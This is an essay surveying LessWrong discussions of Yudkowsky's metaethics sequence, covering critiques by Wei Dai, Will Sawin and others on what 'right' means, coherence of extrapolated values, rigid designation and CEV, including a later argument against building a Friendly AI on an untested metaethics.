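XiXiDu, a frequent critic, had given up religion after realizing that "what I want implies what is right", and was astonished to find people on LessWrong who disagreed. A reader called endoself tried to explain that what is right would stay the same if our brains were different, and that a paperclip maximizer could work out what is right and still have no reason to do it. This explanation matches Yudkowsky's answers well, but it prompted a commenter called TheOtherDave to ask what the word "right" was for. TheOtherDave thought we could simply say that we have certain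 values, endorse them, and want to build machines that serve them, and that talk of right and wrong added only confusion.

TheOtherDave had a similar doubt about ata's remark that we "happen to care" about being moral. The remark implies that we might have cared about something else. But if morality includes everything that humans value, it's hard to name anything a human could have cared about instead. When someone suggested that psychopaths don't care much about morality, TheOtherDave replied that what they do care about seems to be in the big computation too. This creates a problem for Yudkowsky, who wanted morality to include nearly everything humans care about but also wanted to say that the psychopath with the pie is being unfair. TheOtherDave suggested resolving it by treating some values, such as concern for other people's happiness, as necessary to being moral.

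In this part of the thread, Yudkowsky insisted that humans and an imagined species of "Babykillers" aren't talking about the same subject when they debate what to do next, so their different choices don't amount to a disagreement. TheOtherDave restated the situation without the word "disagreement", saying that the Babykillers want this baby dead, humans want it to have fun, and both can't happen. Ata answered that this left out whether argument could help. Two sufficiently rational people who disagree have a good chance of settling the matter by argument, while humans and Babykillers have no such chance. On this account, saying that two people disagree is partly a prediction that argument could settle the matter.

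### How readers used the summary in 2012

In 2012 a reader who had read the sequence twice and still wondered what its substance was asked for a summary. Someone linked to Chappell's comment as a clear and concise explanation. Its score suggested that the community thought it accurate, though the person who linked to it noted that Yudkowsky had never explicitly endorsed it. Another reader pointed out that the votes might have come after Muehlhauser marked it as his favorite answer.

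One commenter was amazed that people attributed this view to Yudkowsky. To the commenter, it looked like plain egoism that included the egoist's moral preferences. Yudkowsky was known for the slogan "Shut up and multiply", which means adding up an act's effects on everyone even when one's feelings resist, and this seemed to give everyone's interests equal weight. The talk of an idealized computation also seemed to describe a single algorithm for everyone. The commenter would have been pleased to learn that each person gets their own algorithm, but had always thought that Yudkowsky agreed with Chappell, and found it strange that Chappell was now saying Yudkowsky held the commenter's own view.

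A defender of the summary replied that this confused a theory of what "right" means with a theory of which acts are right. If a philanthropist's list consists of everyone's joy and freedom, then "right", as the philanthropist uses it, calls for the same impartial adding-up that the slogan recommends. The list comes from the philanthropist's values, but "right" doesn't mean "what I value", so the philanthropist can say without contradiction that the baby-eating aliens should stop eating babies even though they don't want to.

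The commenter replied with an analogy. If I love root beer, a definition of "yummy" on which root beer isn't yummy for me is useless for discussing what I like. Similarly, if I tell an agent that it should act against its deepest values, it will ignore me. This is true, and Yudkowsky had made the same point about the paperclip maximizer, but it's an objection to Yudkowsky's theory, not to Chappell's account of it. The commenter was right, though, that Yudkowsky's posts contain something that a separate list for each speaker leaves out.

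Another reader defended the theory by comparing "good" with "green". A thing is green if it gives off much more light between 520 and 570 nanometers than in the neighboring bands. We have a word for this because of the cells in our eyes, and creatures that saw ultraviolet light might have had a word, "breen", for a different band. It still makes sense to ask whether tyrannosaurs were green, although no human ever saw one. This is Chappell's distinction with eyes in place of desires. It is easier to follow because people don't usually think "green" means "what my eyes respond to".

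The same discussion included a formula that a reader called steven had proposed in 2008 and Yudkowsky had agreed with at the time. On this formula, when Ann says that Ben should keep his promise, she is saying that keeping it solves a certain problem, and the mental machinery they share determines which problem. Chappell's version depends only on the speaker's values, but steven's requires that Ann and Ben share something, or at least that Ann believes they do. His version explains why Bob and Sally would both be mistaken if their standards turned out to differ. But it can't easily explain how Yudkowsky can tell a paperclip maximizer what it should do, since he shares no such machinery with it.

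One participant doubted that even two humans could always rely on it. Hanson apparently accepted that a vast population of people with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, while Yudkowsky seemed to regard that conclusion as a failure to be avoided. The participant didn't expect more information to make them agree. If it wouldn't, then on steven's formula Hanson and Yudkowsky couldn't really tell each other what they should do.

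## Critics who thought they understood the theory and rejected it

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, told Chappell in 2011 that Chappell's summary left out the computation. Dai thought he knew roughly what Yudkowsky meant by it, but he still thought the theory was wrong. Over the next two years he gave several reasons, and Will Sawin, another LessWrong writer, gave a different kind of reason.

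### If a person's values don't cohere

Dai made his simplest argument in a comment in early 2011. Like Marcello in 2008, he thought we might live in a world where a typical person's morality, once extrapolated, isn't coherent. In that world, Yudkowsky's "right" wouldn't designate anything. But Dai argued that the word should still mean something there, so Yudkowsky must be wrong about what it means.

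Suppose a woman is deciding whether to give up her job to look after her father. She would conclude that she should if she heard the best arguments about duty first, and that she shouldn't if she heard the best arguments about independence first. Suppose too that her answers to all other moral questions depend on the order of the arguments in the same way. Yudkowsky's theory then implies that there is no fact about what she should do, even though she seems to be asking a real question and still has to decide.

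When someone asked what "right" would mean in such a case, Dai said he hadn't yet found a satisfactory theory, but that the answer had to be at least as good as "my current (unextrapolated) preferences", and that "nothing" was a worse answer. Another commenter doubted that anyone could reach so strong a conclusion from Yudkowsky's non-technical writings, since he might have meant something else or left the idea imprecise. Dai, who was rejecting the theory as he understood it, agreed that better definitions of "extrapolation" or "coherence" might rescue the general approach.

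The argument works only if coherence fails very thoroughly. If every order of arguments led the woman to condemn torture, and only her views on eating fish depended on the order, "right" would have a definite application to torture but not to eating fish. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this. A word can also mean something without referring to anything. Chemists once used "phlogiston" to mean a substance they thought burning things gave off, though no such substance exists. Yudkowsky could say that people in Dai's world are asking where all the arguments lead, and that the arguments don't lead to any single conclusion. He would then have to accept an error theory for that world, which would be awkward because he had promised to leave ordinary morality as it was.

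Dai's demand for something at least as good as present preferences is harder to meet. Yudkowsky could add a rule that people fall back on their present values when extrapolation fails, but the woman was hoping to check those values, and under this rule she would keep them unchecked.

This objection counts against any reading of the sequence that idealizes the speaker's values. That includes Chappell's summary, because an idealized speaker's list could turn out to be empty. Drawing up the list from the speaker's present values would avoid the problem, but then the theory could no longer explain how a slaveholder can be wrong by his own standard.

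### What Idealized Eliezer means by "right"

Dai (2011), in *Another Argument Against Eliezer's Meta-Ethics*, offered an argument he thought was better because it didn't depend on the details of extrapolation or coherence. He took Yudkowsky to be saying that "right" refers to properties of a certain computation, essentially an idealized Yudkowsky with more resources and some safeguards. Dai called this version Idealized Eliezer and the actual man Base Eliezer. He then asked whether Idealized Eliezer uses the word "right" and, if so, what he means by it.

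Dai considered three possibilities for how Idealized Eliezer uses the word "right". He might not use it at all, which Dai found implausible. He might use it in the same sense as Base Eliezer. Then, when he wonders whether Eliezer should save a certain person, he will notice that the answer is yes if he thinks it is yes, which gives him no basis for deciding. Dai compared this to the trouble with Löb's theorem. Finally, Idealized Eliezer might mean something else by "right", in which case Base Eliezer, on learning this, should conclude that morality isn't what he thinks it is.

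Tyrrell McAllister replied that if the other two answers fail, it becomes more plausible that Idealized Eliezer doesn't use the word. A commenter called TheOtherDave was already inclined to believe that Idealized Dave wouldn't use it, and would just talk about the likely consequences of actions and the features that made him rank one above another. Dai asked how anyone would specify an idealized self that reasons about morality without moral words. Dai added that Yudkowsky almost certainly wouldn't like the result if he deleted everything connected with "right" and "should" from his own mind.

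ArisKatsaris thought the argument proved far too much. Suppose Idealized Aris knows the exact height of Everest and the actual Aris doesn't. By the same reasoning, either Idealized Aris never uses the word "height", or the actual Aris already knows how high Everest is, or "height" doesn't mean what he thinks it means. Dai answered that his argument didn't rely on this mistake, and he was right. Idealized Aris can measure the mountain, and his opinion makes no difference to how high it is. Dai's circle arises because, on his account of the theory, Idealized Eliezer's opinion determines the answer.

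jimrandomh answered in programming terms, treating Idealized Eliezer as a function that takes a statement and returns a score for its goodness. While the function is running, the thought "X is moral" amounts to stopping and returning a score for X, and asking whether Y is moral amounts to running the function again on Y. This is recursion, which is harmless if every chain of calls eventually ends. For example, a program can work out 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 by multiplying 5 by the result for 4, and so on down to 1. A function that had to call itself on X to score X would never finish, so Idealized Eliezer can't work like that.

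Dai called this perhaps the most promising solution, but he wondered how the function would handle arguments about how to score things. For example, utilitarians who want the greatest total happiness disagree with those who want the highest average about whether adding a moderately happy person to a very happy world improves it. Base Eliezer would want good arguments on this question to influence his idealized self. But it isn't clear what Idealized Eliezer means by "right" while he considers them, since he can't consult a score whose formula is in dispute. Vladimir Nesov suggested that Idealized Eliezer could be evaluating possible improvements to himself, but this doesn't explain what makes a change an improvement.

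In another reply, Orthonormal cited *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, from the sequence, and a robot from the book *Good and Real*. A properly constructed street-crossing robot doesn't reason that because it only ever crosses when it's safe, it must be safe to cross now. Orthonormal thought that both Eliezers mean "the output of algorithm X" by "right", and that one of them happening to be algorithm X doesn't create a vicious circle.

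Dai thought everything depended on the phrase "properly constructed". The robot can look at traffic. Idealized Eliezer would have something similar to look at if "right" had a definition that didn't mention "right", but he has nothing like that if "right" means only his own output. Cousin_it replied with the example of the pebblesorters, who find their own word for "correct" mysterious even though the computation behind their preferences just counts pebbles. That reply works for pebblesorters because we can define a prime number without mentioning anyone's opinion of heaps. Nobody has written down an equivalent definition of "right" for humans, though Yudkowsky's long question about saving people and having more fun is a start.

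Dai admitted that he wasn't totally sure what his own argument meant. He suspected that Yudkowsky hadn't really disposed of the question "what does 'right' mean?", and the argument was his attempt to explain that suspicion. As stated, it assumes that "right" stands for the verdict of an idealized self. That is very close to Toby Ord's summary, which Yudkowsky had rejected in 2008. On Chappell's summary, Idealized Eliezer can use "right" in the same sense as Base Eliezer without circularity, by checking whether saving the person promotes the things on the list. He runs into difficulty only when he asks whether the right things are on the list, which is much the same difficulty Chappell had found in the theory through a different argument.

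### Is morality like mathematics?

Yudkowsky (2012) tried again in December of that year to say what kind of thing moral truth is. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, he asked readers to imagine a heap of two apples and a heap of three on a table. The product of the two numbers is 6, although nobody would find a 6 by grinding up the table. He thought it equally unsurprising that nobody can find an atom of justice. He argued that changing the physical state of anything, whether a stone tablet or God, can't make it good to slaughter babies. He therefore concluded that what is right must be a logical matter and not a physical one, and described moral judgment as "logic all the way down".

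A few weeks later Dai (2012), in *Morality Isn't Logical*, replied that morality isn't logical in the way mathematics is. He granted that we can describe a person's moral thinking as an algorithm and study the algorithm logically, but said the same is true of literary criticism. Mathematicians have a reliable way of checking proofs, and once they have checked one in a consistent system, they needn't worry that someone will prove the opposite. People who argue about morality have nothing like this, and they reverse one another's arguments all the time.

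As examples, Dai linked to a post by Yudkowsky on "Shut up and multiply" and to one of his own called *Shut Up and Divide?*. Suppose a man cares a lot about one suffering stranger. He can multiply by a million and conclude that he should care enormously about a million of them. But if he notices that news of a million suffering strangers barely moves him, he can divide by a million and conclude that he should hardly care about one. Both calculations are correct, and arithmetic can't determine which feeling he should start from.

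Dai wrote that, for all we know, someone reasoning about fairness may be taking a "random walk", with a conclusion that depends on their mood and the order of the arguments. He said he still wasn't sure what Yudkowsky meant by calling morality logic, so he was partly confused and partly in disagreement. But he thought the word "logic" would encourage people to assume that moral reasoning reaches the same conclusion by every route, and that Yudkowsky had assumed this himself at least once. Yudkowsky had told readers in 2008 that he never claimed extrapolation gives a single outcome, though his comparisons with arithmetic make it easy to expect one.

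One commenter replied with a valid moral argument: every lie is wrong, this would be a lie, so this would be wrong. Another pointed out that literary critics can make valid arguments too. If every author who shows colonial alienation is a post-utopian, and a certain author shows colonial alienation, then that author is a post-utopian. The second commenter had the stronger point, because Dai was worried about where people get their premises. Someone who accepts that every lie is wrong may well change their mind after imagining a terrorist who asks for nuclear launch codes.

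RobbBB gave a more serious answer, comparing present-day moral thinkers to the Pythagoreans. These early Greek mathematicians had no rigorous definition of number and disagreed over whether irrational numbers exist, but their confusion didn't prevent later mathematicians from making the subject precise. RobbBB thought someone might do the same for fairness. Dai answered that he had said only that we don't yet know how to reason carefully about morality and that it may turn out to be impossible, not that it was impossible. He thought the prospects were better in decision theory, the study of how to choose well, because the correct theory would probably be fairly simple, whereas human values may be very complicated.

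RobbBB also divided Yudkowsky's view into separate claims. One was that more precise versions of "fairness" and "harm" are reasonable candidates for what these words mean, even if they aren't exactly what everyone means. Another was that such versions don't commit us to anything stranger than sets, functions and causes. RobbBB added that it's useful to keep using moral terms. Dai said that if he granted the claim about meaning, he couldn't currently think of an objection to the others.

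Yudkowsky liked the division and conceded in his reply that he wasn't claiming to have given morality an "effective" description, meaning roughly one that people could calculate with instead of consulting their feelings. He based his own moral arguments on reasons he hoped other people shared, not on axioms. He did claim that an effective description of those reasons exists, and that one would also exist for any idealized version of them.

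Dai asked what this added. If Yudkowsky meant only that an algorithm can describe our moral thinking, the claim was too weak to distinguish morality from anything else, and if he meant that our reasons amount to unknown axioms that form a consistent system, it was too strong given what anybody knew. Another commenter proposed a middle position that separated what kind of thing morality is from the job of finding it. If someone writes a number on a note and puts it in a box, the box contains a number even if nobody can discover which. This is a good defense of Yudkowsky as long as there is only one note in the box, but Dai's random walk would be more like finding a different note each time we looked.

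A commenter in the thread suggested that moral talk refers to a mathematical object that we can access only through our intuitions, and that someone could in principle identify this object by simulating what a person would say after hearing every possible moral argument, except those that would drive the person insane or take over their mind. Dai asked the commenter to imagine reasoning about a made-up word, "foobar", given only that foobar is whatever you would say about "foobar" after hearing every argument. Once you realize that the definition refers to you, you can say anything about foobar and be right.

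The commenter answered with the example of Alice, in whose language "foobar" already refers to the set {1, 2, 3}. Asking an idealized Alice is an excellent way to find out what foobar is but a bad way to define it, because foobar would still be {1, 2, 3} even if Alice would have said {4, 5, 6} in some other situation. Her mind contains a pointer to the set, and "whatever Alice would say" is a pointer to that pointer. Replacing the first pointer with the second would leave a pointer that points only to itself.

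This also removes the circularity in Dai's 2011 argument, since Idealized Eliezer no longer has to treat his own verdict as what makes an act right. But it works because we stipulated from the start that Alice's word has a definite reference. Dai asked what corresponds to {1, 2, 3} in morality. The commenter had no short definition, and conceded that hearing an argument might change a person's intuitions so much that they were no longer talking about the same thing, a possibility the commenter called "worrying". Dai thought humans pretty likely do work this way, and doubted that anyone had written a post arguing otherwise.

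The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, thought Yudkowsky was largely right. He pointed out against Dai that logic includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where mathematical proof isn't available. He also thought moral disagreement showed very little, since people deny climate change and evolution too. One of his readers raised a worry closer to Dai's main one, that people's moral judgments change with the smell of the room. Pigliucci replied that these judgments do change in this way, but ought not to.

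That reply is easier for Pigliucci than for Yudkowsky. Anyone who thinks moral standards don't depend on where a particular person's reasoning leads can dismiss the smell as a source of error. Yudkowsky's standard includes the person's own responses to arguments, so he still has to explain what counts as an argument. For the same reason, Dai's random walk is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's theory than for Chappell's view. If people's moral reasoning wanders, Chappell can say they are bad at finding the moral facts, while Yudkowsky may have to say there is no fact to find. Reading "right" as a fixed list doesn't help him much, because moral reasoning also determines what an idealized speaker would put on the list.

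Pigliucci did reject "all the way down". He thought Yudkowsky had simply assumed that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. In his view, logic can't supply its own starting points, which come instead from the biology of social animals like us. A reader called Ian suspected Yudkowsky would agree that biology explains why humans care about this particular logical function. Pigliucci didn't see how Yudkowsky could coherently say so, but the position is coherent. Biology can explain why Fred uses Sexiness_20934, and it can still be a logical fact that the function gives the woman a 5.

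### Disagreeing about what matters

In *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* (2011), Will Sawin argued that people who use "should" differently disagree about what matters, not about definitions. His objection resembles the one Chappell had made using the example of Bob and Sally, but it focuses on what two people still dispute after they have explained their terms.

Two doctors with one dose of a drug might disagree about who should get it, with the first favoring the youngest patient and the second the sickest. If they were only using "should" in two senses, as people do with "bank", they could clear up the confusion and stop arguing. But even if they define their terms carefully and agree to say "should-by-age" and "should-by-need", they will still disagree about who gets the dose.

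Yudkowsky answered cases like this in *By Which It May Be Judged*, where he gave three explanations for a quarrel over what is fair. People may share a standard but misapply it, as when someone wrongly infers that three starving people must split a pie that can keep only one of them alive. They may be mistaken about the facts, such as how many pies there are. Or they may attach different functions to the word "fair", and then they are "just different people wanting different things". So he would treat the doctors as he had treated Bob and Sally. If their standards really differ, they are in conflict but have no shared subject to be mistaken about.

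In the thread under *Morality Isn't Logical*, RobbBB similarly recommended that anyone who finds "morality" ambiguous stipulate a meaning and carry on. RobbBB offered Dai several meanings, such as whatever procedure best increases good experience relative to bad, or whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone who has any. Dai didn't choose one, and said he meant the part of "what you really ought, all things considered, to do" that concerns values. His answer supports Sawin, because someone who has several clear definitions can still want to know which to live by.

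Yudkowsky had anticipated this use of "really". He argued that if someone worries whether it's *really* better to do right than to make paperclips, their "really" must apply under some condition. Anyone who wrote out that condition would find another ranking of actions, which would probably also put life above paperclips. This is reassuring if the person asking roughly shares Yudkowsky's values. It is less reassuring for the two doctors, because if even their most basic standards differ, they will also mean different things by "really" and "matters".

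But Sawin also has to explain what the doctors disagree about once they agree on every other fact. Chappell answered that there are further facts about reasons. Non-cognitivists answer that the doctors have what the philosopher Charles Stevenson called a disagreement in attitude: they want incompatible things, and each is trying to change what the other wants. Yudkowsky described the situation in almost the same way but declined to call it disagreement. If he and Sawin differed only on that point, their dispute would be about the word "disagree". It is about more than the word if Sawin is right that one of the doctors can be mistaken about what matters.

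Sawin's objection is strongest against readings that give each speaker a separate list, such as Chappell's summary or Matt Simpson's "should-by-your-standard". It is weaker against steven's formula, on which human speakers are trying to solve the same problem and only the paperclip maximizer is not. On that reading the doctors probably are disagreeing, because at least one of them has the wrong answer to a common question.

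### Building a contested theory into an AI

Thirteen years later, Dai was still citing *Morality Isn't Logical*, by then in an argument about how to develop AI. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai (2025) looked back at a plan to build a Friendly AI powerful enough to alter the world. The plan came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Dai argued that people had good enough reasons at the time to see that the plan was a bad idea, even before they knew how hard the technical work would be.

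Part of Dai's case was that MIRI would have had to invent its own metaethics. He called this "roll your own metaethics", after the advice to programmers never to invent their own encryption. Some cryptographic systems have gone into wide use with published proofs of their security, and years later someone has found that the proof relied on a false assumption. Dai pointed out that the whole research community could check those proofs and had strong incentives to find flaws. A small team working fast and in secret on a much less well understood problem would not have that help.

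In the discussion that December, Dai cited Yudkowsky's claim to have solved metaethics as an example of overconfidence. He thought it was a bad plan to solve philosophical problems on a deadline and put the solutions into an AI, especially when most professional philosophers thought the solutions were wrong. He said this applied to everyone else's efforts as much as to Yudkowsky's.

In reply, one commenter recalled how often Yudkowsky's sequences mention that most people in the world believe in God, and that anyone who wants the truth must therefore be comfortable rejecting popular beliefs. The commenter asked what Dai would say to someone who thought academic philosophy was too broken for its opinion to count. But the commenter also noted that being confident that almost everyone is wrong is different from being confident in an answer you have worked out yourself. This distinction fits the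 metaethics posts quite well. Yudkowsky makes a strong case against the popular hope that some argument would persuade every possible mind, but readers can accept that case without accepting his own answer, that "right" refers to one big computation.

Another participant agreed that Yudkowsky had been somewhat overconfident about finding solutions, but saw no sign that he would have mistaken a false solution for a true one. Dai recalled once asking Yudkowsky how the rest of the team would catch his mistakes if he was its only philosopher. Dai would be more comfortable if thousands of world-class researchers had examined the ideas for years or decades. A third participant thought that even a large international project would at best be devising its own metaethics. That may be true, but then Dai's concern would apply to such a project too, and MIRI's plan would be no safer.

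The participant who had defended Yudkowsky also thought the comparison with cryptography proved too much. Many amateurs have trusted insecure systems they designed themselves, but an expert can still know that a system is secure against certain kinds of attack, because experts have definitions of what an attacker can do and what counts as breaking in. Yudkowsky said in 2012 that he didn't yet have a description of morality that anyone could calculate with, so it's hard to see how a colleague could have checked an AI against one.

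## The 2013 thread on why readers had not understood

Wei Dai thought he knew roughly what Yudkowsky meant, and rejected it. Other readers found the sequence clear and couldn't see why anyone had trouble with it. One of them, Chris Hallquist, posted *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?* on LessWrong on 29 October 2013. He was thinking of writing his own explanation and wanted to know what it should address. He had looked through the comments on the original posts, but apart from many arguments about whether Yudkowsky was a relativist, he couldn't tell what had bothered people.

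The question drew 231 comments. Yudkowsky didn't join in. The commenter buybuydandavis found it peculiar that people kept debating what Yudkowsky had concluded while he was "wandering about here somewhere".

Hallquist suggested two reasons he might have been an unusual reader. He had already read *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky's story about humans who meet baby-eating aliens, and he had studied academic philosophy, which led him to think of rigid designators independently of Chappell. The philosophy can't have been essential, since a reader called TsviBT had never heard of rigid designators and found the sequence made perfect sense. It wasn't enough either, since Muehlhauser knew the professional vocabulary well and thought this might be why he found Yudkowsky's confusing. Another reader, Manfred, didn't understand the posts at first and blamed not having fully absorbed *A Human's Guide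 to Words*, an earlier Yudkowsky series on which they rely heavily.

### Two senses of "good"

Ishaan wrote the highest-scoring comment, with 38 points. Ishaan thought readers were confused because Yudkowsky says both that there are definite, non-arbitrary truths about morality and that no argument would persuade every mind. These claims seem to conflict only if we overlook that people use "good" in two senses.

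In the fixed sense, "good" refers to what human values favor, whoever is speaking, so pebblesorters, who care about prime heaps, don't care about good or evil at all. In the varying sense, each agent's good is its own views about how everyone should act, so pebblesorters think prime heaps are good. Even in this sense, "good" doesn't mean whatever an agent wants. Ishaan imagined a selfish pebblesorter who hoards pebbles to make more heaps personally, whereas a good one just wants there to be as many correct heaps as possible.

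Ishaan thought that Yudkowsky used the fixed sense and his confused readers used the varying one, so they were describing nearly the same facts in different languages. The dispute was like asking whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it, and Ishaan recommended using a separate word for each sense.

Yudkowsky had already tried this in August 2008 with "h-right" and "p-right". A reader called Dorikka found "h-right" sensible but stopped reading shortly after Yudkowsky seemed to simply declare that h-right was right. Ishaan's diagnosis fits Dorikka well but not Chappell, who had described both ways of using the word in his KillerRichard example and objected that people who disagree about morality aren't just using different words.

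Ishaan also did not define the fixed sense precisely. He equated it with human CEV, and a commenter called TheAncientGeek asked whether this meant the extrapolated values of each human or of humanity as a whole. Ishaan replied that the description was ambiguous because Yudkowsky's own usage was.

Eugine_Nier doubted that the two claims could explain the confusion, since both are also true of physics and nobody seems confused about that. Ishaan answered that rational agents ought to converge on the laws of physics. Eugine_Nier replied that this is only because we count doing so as part of being rational. Another participant said that two sides who disagree about physics can test their views by going to war, and the side closer to the truth will succeed in killing the other. A war over morality, in this participant's view, would teach nobody anything, except perhaps that almost everyone dislikes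 such wars.

A mind with false beliefs about physics will tend to fail at its own projects, but a paperclip maximizer can ignore morality and still make paperclips very efficiently.

Rob Bensinger, who had posted as RobbBB in Dai's thread, asked how any of this differed from taste in ice cream. His preference for vanilla over chocolate wasn't arbitrary, he said, because it had physical causes and he couldn't will himself to change it. Anyone could investigate it and make definite statements about it, yet no argument would persuade every possible mind to like vanilla. When buybuydandavis said that Yudkowsky sometimes seemed to claim more, that all normal humans share a morality, Bensinger said the analogy was easy to fix by comparing morality to a taste for ice cream in general, which almost every human has.

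The comparison shows that Yudkowsky's two claims are compatible, but it describes a view he had rejected. In 2008 he contrasted morality with ice cream, because a change in someone's tastes changes which flavor they should choose. Bensinger's patch doesn't remove the difference, because if everyone stopped liking ice cream there would be no point in serving it. Bensinger also said that moral facts can't be stated without referring to the preferences in particular brains. Yudkowsky had denied this, saying that a full specification of Sexiness_20934 wouldn't mention Fred.

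Tyrrell McAllister noticed the same problem in Ishaan's account. If "good" means what human CEV favors, it seems that different things would have been good if our CEV had been different, and Yudkowsky wants to deny this. McAllister suggested that "good" means roughly what our CEV favors in the actual world, right now. People in an imagined world may have a different CEV, but it doesn't determine what is good there.

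This gives the right answer about the murder pill. But it isn't quite what Yudkowsky said, because it makes every moral claim a claim about us. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Obert's reason not to kill was that the victim has an inner life, not that humanity's actual CEV forbids killing.

### The cake example

A commenter called gjm put the problem more bluntly. Yudkowsky says loudly that he is no relativist, gjm wrote, but his view amounts to defining "good" as what humans in fact value and then announcing that happiness is objectively good, which sounds to many people like relativism with word games added.

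In reply, nshepperd blamed a failure to distinguish *sense* from *reference*. The reference of an expression is the thing it stands for, and its sense is roughly how it picks that thing out. For example, "the number of planets" and "eight" refer to the same number but have different senses. If the solar system had formed with one more planet, "the number of planets" would refer to nine, but "eight" would still refer to the same number as it does now.

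To apply this to morality, nshepperd supposed that humans value cake. We could define "good" as "whatever humans value" or as "cake", and at present both definitions pick out cake. Now suppose a pill makes everyone value gravel instead. Under the first definition, gravel has become good and cake no longer is, while under the second, cake is still good even though nobody values it. In nshepperd's view, Yudkowsky uses "good" in the second way, but with a long list that includes happiness and fun in place of cake.

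Gjm conceded the point at once, called the original comment "downright misleading", and endorsed nshepperd's description of Yudkowsky's position. Gjm said that writing on a tablet had encouraged brevity. The concession is good evidence for nshepperd's diagnosis, because Gjm knew what Yudkowsky meant and still wrote "what human beings, in fact, value" when trying to be brief. A reader who saw only the short version would naturally take it as a definition.

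In another part of the thread, nshepperd gave a practical way to tell the two definitions apart. Someone told to sort pebbles into prime heaps will start by calculating some primes, since the definition of "prime" doesn't mention pebblesorters. But someone told to do whatever pebblesorters care about will have to find a pebblesorter and question it.

Viliam_Bur replied that we would have to question some humans to find out what human CEV is, but that if somebody gave us the source code of a Friendly AI, we could just run it. He still saw one difference from the pebblesorters. Studying the code would probably teach us something about humans, because humans care about humans, whereas studying primes teaches us nothing about pebblesorters. nshepperd's distinction is easy to miss in the moral case partly because nobody has written the code. For now we can learn what is on the list only by studying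 people, which makes it easy to conclude that the list is about them.

Vaniver compared the fact that the Parthenon's design has 46 exterior columns with the fact that 15 × 2 + 8 × 2 is 46. The architects could have chosen a different number of columns, but the sum couldn't have been different. Vaniver thought h-right was objective in the way the number of columns is, because any scientific observer could discover it by studying humanity, and objected that Yudkowsky seemed to treat it like the sum. On nshepperd's account, both comparisons are apt. Humans could have ended up with a different standard, just as the Parthenon could have had a different number of columns, but what this standard implies about a given murder couldn't have been different, just as the sum couldn't.

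A reader called Jack thought nshepperd had described the argument excellently, but asked why we should "bother with the middle man". If nobody can define "good" without checking what humans value, Jack asked, why add goodness to our list of things that exist? Nshepperd answered that people who valued cake would want a word for it, especially to distinguish plans that lead to cake from plans that don't, and that using the word wouldn't commit them to a separate realm containing the form of cake. Jack had no objection as long as everyone understood that we hadn't discovered goodness out in the world, but thought most people didn't.

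TheAncientGeek asked why, if "good" just refers to the things we value, it makes sense to wonder whether we value the right things. Nshepperd replied that any claim we are unsure of seems as if it could be true or false, even if it is necessarily true, and gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved. No one fully knows what they mean by "good" or what they value, so no one can simply compare the two.

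TheAncientGeek also said that if what "good" refers to depends on what is in the speaker's head, the theory is relativist, whatever the word's sense. The cake example can't answer this because it includes only one set of values. Suppose Ann values cake and Ben values pie. Both can truthfully say that a pill wouldn't change what is good, but they may still be referring to different things. Nshepperd's diagnosis therefore fits readers who think the pill would make murder right, but not Nick Tarleton, who had understood that part of the theory in 2008 and was asking about differences between speakers.

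### The charge about rigid designation

Larks, another reader who had studied academic philosophy, found the sequence much clearer after realizing that it was basically about rigid designation. But Larks wrote that it hadn't helped when Yudkowsky started using the term himself, incorrectly. Hallquist hadn't noticed any misuse and asked for details.

The philosopher Saul Kripke coined the term "rigid designator", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators*. Names like "George Washington" are rigid, but "the first person to climb Everest" isn't, because it would have fitted someone else if an earlier expedition had succeeded.

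Larks thought Yudkowsky had mistaken rigidity for a magic connection between a sound and an object, so that the sound would refer to that object no matter who made it. But rigidity concerns only how a particular speaker uses a word, and other speakers can use the same sound for something else.

The charge is accurate. In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky rejected the comparison with rigid designation on the grounds that a person may connect the sound "numbers" with geometry, and commenters told him much the same then. He replied to one of them, a philosopher posting as tristanhaze, that he would like to delete the paragraph, but then somebody else would tell him his essay was just a rigid-designation theory of morality, as people had several times before. He asked if anyone had a good idea for resolving this.

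The commenter komponisto suggested that Yudkowsky had confused rigid designation with *semantic externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. This may explain part of the mistake, since an externalist can say that a person is wrong about what their own word refers to. But externalists don't think that a sound alone determines what a word refers to either. In Putnam's Twin Earth example, people use the sound "water" to refer to a different substance, XYZ.

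Kripke's best-known examples of rigid designators are names of particular objects, but "right" and "fair" aren't names. Tristanhaze mentioned a controversy over such words but thought it natural to call "is fair" rigid, because we use it to attribute the same property in every situation we imagine, unlike "possesses my favourite property". By contrast, Scott Soames, who wrote the book *Beyond Rigidity*, says in *Rep Critics of Beyond Rigidity* (2023) that "blue" rigidly designates a color, while "is blue" designates the set of blue things, which varies between possible worlds. By analogy, "rightness" could be rigid even if "is right" couldn't. That would be enough for the murder pill, since Yudkowsky needs the property to stay the same, not the set of acts that have it.

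Larks's charge doesn't explain the early confusion, though, because Yudkowsky didn't use the term in the 2008 posts. His misuse of it in 2012 can't have misled Hanson or Ord. It could only have added to the confusion of later readers, especially those who had learned from Chappell's summary to think of the theory in these terms.

### An ethical theory without a metaethics?

Komponisto had a different complaint about the sequence, which was that it argued for the wrong thing. In komponisto's view, Yudkowsky argued for an ethical theory about humans:

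morality(humans) = CEV(humans)

He also seemed to rely on a more general metaethical theory, for which he never argued:

for every X, morality(X) = CEV(X)

Komponisto thought Yudkowsky had instead spent much of his effort preventing misunderstandings of the theory about humans. *The Bedrock of Morality: Arbitrary?* denies that the theory makes human CEV the morality of every other kind of mind as well. *No License To Be Human* denies that altering human values tomorrow would change what we mean today by "morality". Komponisto felt both denials were beside the point.

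TheOtherDave would have been surprised if Yudkowsky believed either equation. Yudkowsky might think only that CEV is the best usable approximation to morality anyone has found. Similarly, a person can think that freezing a brain is more likely than burial to preserve its information, without thinking that freezing does so reliably. Komponisto hadn't meant to distinguish so finely. But the distinction matters, because an equation suggests that CEV is what makes acts right, whereas Yudkowsky had offered it as a goal for an AI.

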